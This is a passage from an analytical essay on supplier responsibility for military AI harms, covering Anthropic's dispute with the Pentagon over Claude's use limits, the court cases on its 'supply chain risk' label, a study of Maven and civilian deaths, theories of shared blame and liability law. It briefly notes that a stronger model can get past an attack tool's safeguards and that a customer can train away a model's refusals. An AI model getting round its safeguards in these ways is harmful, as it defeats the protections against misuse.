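Anthropic's best defense is that the Pentagon punished it for asking questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested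 there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. If a customer treats a supplier's question as a threat, the customer is partly to blame for what the supplier doesn't know.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The Pentagon accepted these terms for some time, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

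That autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

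Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation the government can use to shut a company out of defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The California court later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential to national security.

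Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Trump gave the military and some other agencies up to six months to phase out Claude, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. The missile hit the school in Minab on 28 February.

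Anthropic was thus under some pressure to keep cooperating when the war began, but this is a weak excuse because it had supplied the model willingly and had not objected to its use in targeting. Its two prohibitions would not have covered the invented analyst's request, or the Minab strike if a person approved it. A supplier can deserve credit for refusing some dangerous uses and still be responsible for those it permitted.

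The prohibitions were also only contractual promises. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon was keeping them. They still had some value, since a user who wanted to ignore them would have had to break a contract, perhaps with a contractor's lawyers watching. If Anthropic had agreed to "all lawful uses", it would have consented in advance to any prohibited use that was lawful.

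### Elected officials and private vetoes

The government's argument is better than the insults its officials posted online. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change surveillance law, and courts can review what the government does, but nobody elected Amodei. A company also knows less than the Pentagon about an enemy's plans.

An army also needs to know before a battle what its tools will do. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to discuss its policy. If Anthropic can set such terms, so can every other supplier. A company with different politics might forbid the use of its software to defend an ally, and people who admire Anthropic's restrictions would probably object to that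 restriction.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, says a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The think tank filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

The argument is strongest once an army depends on a product. A limit that looked harmless when the Pentagon signed the contract could leave soldiers without a tool they had trained with. But Anthropic's prohibitions were in the terms from the start, and it was the Pentagon that wanted to change them.

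Both sides also accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude. A supplier that states its limits before a sale leaves elected officials free to decide how to fight, though with a different product. Promising unrestricted use and then withdrawing it during an operation would be much closer to a veto.

An elected government's authority also does not settle what a supplier may do in good conscience. A lawful use can be wrong, and the user often decides in secret whether a use is lawful. The strike in the invented case was a war crime, so a contract for all lawful uses would have excluded it, but the ministry that ordered the strike would also have interpreted the contract.

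The government's argument reduces the supplier's blame in some cases. If reasonable people can disagree about whether an operation is legal and wise, a company that defers to officials with better information has a good excuse, as an honest exporter does when a licensing office makes a mistake. The excuse is much weaker when the company already has evidence that the customer is killing civilians unlawfully.

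### Two courts on the "supply chain risk"

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close". The government had based the designation on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
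|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military procurement from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person, even with good motives, may manipulate a product so that it fails to function |
| Result for Anthropic | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. The government had suggested that Anthropic might have a back door into its deployed models, but then retreated from that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

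The appeals court divided two to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but it said the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but the Pentagon would eventually need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

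The ruling treats a supplier's influence over what its model will refuse as a danger to the customer. Morally, the same influence is a reason to expect more of the supplier. These views can both be true, since the Pentagon may reasonably avoid a model that could refuse an order, even if the supplier has good reason to prefer losing the sale.

Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law targeted deception and subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The threat would give later suppliers only a small excuse for agreeing, since a large company can usually survive losing a customer.

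On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

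### The suppliers who said yes

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". As the head of a rival company, he was not a neutral judge of the contract. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

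OpenAI's speed in signing a contract and Palantir's replacement of Google in 2018 seem to support the inconsequence argument, but replacing a model takes much longer than signing a contract. The Pentagon's plan allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and the bombing of Iran began long before that period ended. A supplier that refuses before its product is embedded may therefore achieve less than one that withdraws afterwards, but it does not leave soldiers without a tool they rely on.

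OpenAI's responsibility depends on what it permits, what it can see and what its model does. Replacing Anthropic would not in itself put OpenAI at fault. If the safety layer can detect and stop unlawful requests, OpenAI could have more control over military use than Anthropic had, and bear more responsibility if it fails to use that control.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm from US operations in Somalia increased after the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced this harm or made targeting more accurate. The study, produced for the monitoring group Airwars and published in partnership with The Intercept in November 2026, tests the claim, often made by suppliers in defending military AI, that better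 information spares civilians.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Syria that shows how such software can add to harm. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were on their way home from work, but the military rejected his claim. If he is right, detecting more vehicles did not protect civilians in this case, because no one had established who was in the vehicle.

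It is much harder to show that Maven caused the rise in Somalia. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly exempted parts of the country from rules that required near certainty about the effects of a strike (The Intercept (2020)). The United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before, according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*.

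If the number of strikes tripled and each remained as dangerous to civilians as before, deaths would triple even if the software had no effect. If the software made each strike a third less deadly, deaths would still double, and comparing totals would make a life-saving tool look harmful. Looser rules could also make each strike more dangerous, so deaths per strike would not isolate the software's effect either.

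Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions since 2007 and estimates that American forces killed between 91 and 167 civilians, of whom the military has confirmed five. With so few deaths over so many years, one or two strikes that killed many civilians could change the result. The military also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it.

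The study is therefore weak evidence that AI made the strikes deadlier, but it is a reason to question claims that AI made them safer. It also concerns image recognition rather than language models, so it cannot show how Claude affected the war in Iran. The Pentagon has the records that would allow a better comparison. A company that justifies military sales on the grounds that its product saves lives could ask to see those records, or ask for an independent review of them, before it signs a contract.

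## Dividing blame and liability among many suppliers

The American military got Claude as part of a system that Palantir built, which ran alongside other companies' software. Many modern weapons similarly depend on several suppliers. When more than one supplier has done wrong, people naturally talk about dividing the blame, as though there were a fixed amount of it.

### Whether blame has to add up

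Blame does not seem to be a fixed sum that wrongdoers divide among themselves. Suppose the model supplier in the invented strike had hired one contractor to run its computers and another to run its monitor. If blame were a fixed sum, three companies would share what one had borne before, and a supplier with enough contractors could reduce its share to almost nothing without being more careful or making the families in the school any safer.

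In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed on its own. Each is fully responsible for the death, because the other's shot is no excuse, though neither is solely responsible. Kiener borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not like a pie, where each person's slice shrinks as more people share it.

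The case is harder if it took both bullets to kill the victim. Suppliers are nearly always in this position, since a strike needs a chip, an order and a set of coordinates. Kiener cites the philosopher Sara Bernstein, who found that how much each assassin contributes depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy, each contributes less than an assassin whose bullet was enough on its own. But if it means making a difference, each contributes more, because the victim would have lived if either had not fired.

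Even if each assassin is less responsible here, the other's guilt is not the reason. If a loose roof tile had hit the victim instead of the second bullet, the remaining assassin would have contributed just as much to the death. Kiener relies on a principle from Kaiserman, who helped develop the formula for causal shares, that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between the two.

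Yet other people's involvement does sometimes seem to reduce blame. If twenty people watch a child struggling in a pond, many of us would blame each of them less than a lone bystander. This is probably because each could think that someone else was about to jump in. A bystander who knew that the others would do nothing has no such excuse. Likewise, the number of companies involved makes no difference by itself, but a chipmaker with good reason to think its distributors were screening buyers is less to blame than one that knew nobody was screening them.

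### Holding everyone responsible

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers harms that arise when many people each do something harmless, as when herders each add an animal to a shared pasture and together ruin it. By default, he would hold everyone who helped cause the harm fully responsible, whether or not they intended it or were at fault. He would not hold people responsible if they show that they played no part, and he allows a smaller degree of responsibility for those who could not easily have prevented the harm.

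Floridi illustrates this with two Dutch cases. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court held all three riders in a row responsible, including the two who had been riding lawfully until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In 1931 the same court had considered four boats moored side by side on a river where the limit was three. It held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

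Kiener reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Kiener thinks the real difficulty with harms caused by AI is that too many people are responsible for them. Many other scholars fear the opposite, that AI will create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is responsible for a harm because nobody could control or foresee what the system did.

The argument starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Even so, it would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck, and the parents can demand that he explain what happened and what care he took. In Kiener's view, people owe such an explanation whenever they helped to cause a harm of a kind they had a duty to guard against. If a driverless lorry kills someone, its programmers, testers, interface designers and owner may all owe one. Someone who contributed only a little still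 has a duty to explain, though it may be weaker.

Neither theory shows that every supplier deserves full blame. Floridi aims to prevent harm, and Kiener leaves open whether a supplier is to blame until its answers reveal a fault. On Kiener's view, the microcontroller maker might owe the families an account of who its distributors were and what it had asked them, even if that account showed it had done nothing wrong.

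#### Too many people to call to account

Telling forty companies that they are all fully responsible for an unlawful strike may not lead any of them to act, because each may wait for another to do so. Kiener describes a related dilemma in which there are too many responsible people to call them all to account, but picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, worry that Floridi's default also covers people who could not have foreseen the harm. In their example, a developer builds an AI tool that tests computer networks by attacking them, and gives it the best available safeguards. Somebody later replaces the tool's language model with a stronger one, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted. The developer still helped to cause whatever the tool then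 does, but Happe and colleagues think that blaming them would mean judging their conduct by what people learned only later.

Floridi replies that people can prepare if everyone knows the rule in advance, and that more people will urge caution if more of them expect to answer for a harm. This works for three cyclists, who can call out to one another, but less well for a chipmaker and a commander who have never met. Floridi also admits that some cyclists might become so cautious that they never ride in pairs.

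Kiener suggests that people can volunteer to take responsibility, which allows others to hold them to account without singling them out unfairly. But a company facing a lawsuit is unlikely to volunteer, and if only decent companies volunteered, the worst ones would escape accountability.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, focuses more on what people should do next. Buddeberg draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who thought that blaming individuals for injustice produced by a whole system lets too many of them plead ignorance or powerlessness. Young wanted the people who take part in such a system to share responsibility for changing it. Chipmakers could do this by agreeing to drop any distributor that refuses to ask who its customers are. That might prevent some future strikes, but the survivors of this one still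 wouldn't know whom to blame.

The Dutch cases suggest a better reply, which is to look first to whoever could most easily have put things right. Once the chip was in the drone, the chipmaker was like the three moored boats, unable to do anything. The cloud company and the model supplier were more like the cyclists, since either company could have withdrawn at any time.

### Damages of $10 million

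Compensation has to add up to what the victims lost, but blame may not have a fixed total. If the victims of an accident have lost $10 million, a court should not award them $10 million from each of three defendants. Courts therefore often divide liability into percentages that total 100. These percentages determine who should pay, and need not match how much moral blame each defendant deserves.

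Suppose a court finds the principal 70 per cent responsible for a $10 million loss, one supplier 20 per cent and another 10 per cent, and the principal has no money. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the victims get $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $10 million from any liable party that can pay. A supplier that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, if they are able to pay.

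| Rule | 20 per cent supplier pays | 10 per cent supplier pays | Victims' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Joint and several liability, if the suppliers split the principal's share two to one | $6.67 million | $3.33 million | None |
| Joint and several liability, if the 20 per cent supplier is also insolvent | Nothing | $10 million | None |

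A supplier that was only 10 per cent responsible can reasonably object to paying for the whole loss, especially if its fault was slight. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the victims did nothing wrong. Many American states have limited joint and several liability because of this objection, in some cases to defendants with at least half of the responsibility. Under that limit, the victims in the example would again get only $3 million.

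Such a limit makes least sense when the supplier's fault was failing to guard against the crime that the principal committed. The criminal will usually be assigned most of the fault, so the supplier would pay little however serious the danger it ignored. The American Law Institute's Restatement on dividing liability, an influential summary of American law, would make the careless party liable for the criminal's share as well.

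In the invented strike, the principal belongs to a state, which may have plenty of money but be immune from lawsuits in foreign courts. Immunity would affect the families much as insolvency would, giving them a strong reason to sue the suppliers. But joint and several liability applies only to parties that are themselves liable, and the maker of a component that worked properly is often not liable.

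### Components that work as promised

Section 5 of the Institute's Restatement on product liability makes the seller of a component liable for harm from a finished product in two situations. In the first, the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. In the second, the component was sound, but the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design, and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. Under this rule, a company that sells the same part to thousands of customers does not have to become an expert in all their products.

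The microcontroller maker would not be liable under this rule, because its chip worked and it had never heard of the drone's builder. The model supplier's liability depends on how closely it works with its customers. Selling access to a model and publishing instructions would not count as substantial participation in designing a customer's system. Under the Restatement's commentary, merely giving technical advice about a component or building it to the buyer's specification would not count either.

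A supplier could therefore probably tune a model on a ministry's old reports, at the ministry's request, without losing its protection. It would be at much greater risk of losing it if its engineers helped decide which facts the ministry's targeting software showed to officers, or whether officers could see how old the information was. Jakobs drew a similar line for the shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver.

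In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to the company's chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including one against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google had taken a substantial part in the design.

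Even a model supplier that had helped to design the ministry's whole system would not be liable for the hypothetical strike under this rule, because nothing was defective. The drone flew straight and the summary was accurate. Knowingly building a system for attacking families is far worse than overlooking a bug, but product liability is designed to deal with defects.

#### When the customer has changed the model

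It can also be hard to tell whose part was at fault. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, treats the output of an adapted model as the joint work of the original developer and the customer. If the developer keeps a copy of the original model, investigators can test whether it makes the same mistake. If the original model does not, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer's changes to the model or use of it. They would still hold the developer liable in some cases, such as when it failed to warn of known limitations.

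Testing the original model alone could clear the wrong party. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer writes software that makes a driverless car speed up on a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. The car's owner fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so each might pass if tested separately. Hacker and Holweg also want customers to test the adapted model in the setting where they will use it, which is more likely to reveal such a combination.

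### European rules and American negligence

The European Union's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, extends strict liability to defective software and components. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A component maker can avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. For a non-defective chip or model, the result would often be the same as under the American rule.

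The directive also treats a company that substantially modifies a product, outside the original maker's control, as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as its manufacturer whenever the EU's AI Act treats it as the provider of a new model. Their test would consider how much computing power the change required and whether the change created or increased a risk. Risk should probably matter more, because a customer can remove a model's tendency to refuse with fairly little extra training.

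The AI Act mainly sets duties that companies must meet before anyone suffers harm. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies involved into four groups.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A laboratory that develops a large language model | Document how it built and tested the model, and tell those who build on it about its limits. For models with systemic risk, also assess and reduce that risk. |
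| Fine-tuner | A start-up that trains the model further to give legal advice | Document its changes, if they are large enough to make it the provider of a new model |
| Integrator | A firm that builds the model into hiring software | For high-risk systems, manage the risks, show that the system meets the rules, and design it so that people can oversee it |
| Deployer | A hospital or bank that uses the finished system | For high-risk systems, oversee the system, follow its instructions and keep its logs for at least six months |

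Teichmann explains this division largely by what each company can control and foresee. The Act relaxes some duties for developers who publish their weights, on the grounds that they have given up control over later use. That is a good reason to excuse them from watching users, but not from testing, since developers have full control over a model before they publish it. The Act does not relax these duties for models with systemic risk.

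Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that rules for original developers can fail if other companies make the models more dangerous. A company that adapts a model may not know enough about the original to notice the danger, and the original developer cannot predict every change. Williams and colleagues would still start with the original developers, who generally have more resources, and require them to reduce the risks from later changes. They would add duties for other companies only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

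The Act would not have governed the ministry's system in the invented case, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A product liability claim would fail because there was no defect. The families' best legal argument would probably be that the model supplier was careless in serving this customer.

#### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers in the United States. State courts have not settled whether software is a product at all. Even if it is, product liability may not cover harm from stolen models, or from models that a developer uses only internally or publishes for free. A duty of reasonable care can cover all of these cases, as well as a developer that carelessly entrusts a highly dangerous model to someone, even if the model has no defect.

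Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no claim against its careless developer. Courts could fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things the law would forbid a person to do. Victims also have to prove that the developer was careless, and Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned.

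That inference might not help the families, because a model that accurately summarizes intercepted messages has arguably not malfunctioned. But if the supplier had kept a record of the exchange, the families would have an advantage over the Ukrainians who sued chipmakers in Texas, because they could prove which company's model wrote the summary and when. They would still have to show that a refusal would have prevented the strike, and the commander might have sent a scout instead.

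Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, and therefore wants government bodies or independent experts, as well as lawsuits, to make sure that developers look for dangers and reduce them. Moral criticism need not have this effect, because critics can blame a company for failing to look.

### Grading the three suppliers

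The commander is fully to blame for the strike on the school, whatever the suppliers did. Each supplier's degree of blame needs to be judged separately, and the degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total.

| Factor | Microcontroller maker | Cloud company | Language-model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Real but remote, since several others decided where the chip went | Considerable, since it stored the messages that the analyst used | Considerable, since its model told the commander who was in the school shortly before the order |
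| Knowledge | It knew its chips were in military drones, but not that this builder existed | It knew the unit, and a newspaper had reported that the unit used its service to choose unlawful targets | It knew the ministry and processed the request, and should have known of the newspaper's report |
| Purpose | It did not want the attack | It did not want the attack, though it earned more as the unit stored more | It did not want the attack |
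| Generality | A good excuse for making the chip, but not for careless selling | A weak excuse, since it could have cut off one unit | A weak excuse, since the model could have declined one request |
| Control | Some over its distributors before the sale, and none over this chip afterwards | Eight months in which it could have withdrawn | Control until the model answered |

The microcontroller maker deserves the least blame. Its fault, if any, was that it kept selling through distributors without asking about buyers after reading that its chips were in military drones. If it had insisted on reasonable checks and the reseller had lied, the maker would deserve no blame for this strike.

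The cloud company probably deserves the most blame of the three. It had a public warning about this one customer and plenty of time to act on it. The unit might have found another host, which would have made leaving pointless, but that was not why the company kept providing the service.

The model supplier is almost as much to blame as the cloud company, and a reasonable person could blame it more, because its help was more recent and more closely fitted to the attack. But the analyst did not say that the commander wanted to frighten the district, and an officer trying to spare civilians would have wanted the same summary. Most of the model supplier's fault came earlier, when it served the ministry without asking about the reported targets. If the request had revealed the plan, or if an employee had read such a request and let it through, the model supplier would be more to blame than the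 cloud company.

If the analyst had used an open-weight model, its developer would rank close to the chipmaker. The gap between the chipmaker and the other two companies is clear, but the order of those two is a close judgment. Assigning percentages would not make either comparison more accurate.

The cloud company and the model supplier should also help compensate the families, since they contributed to the deaths and were at fault. If the ministry refuses to pay, the two companies should not use its greater guilt as a reason to offer almost nothing. The microcontroller maker may owe no money, but it should use the chip's markings to help investigators find out who sold the chip to the drone's builder.
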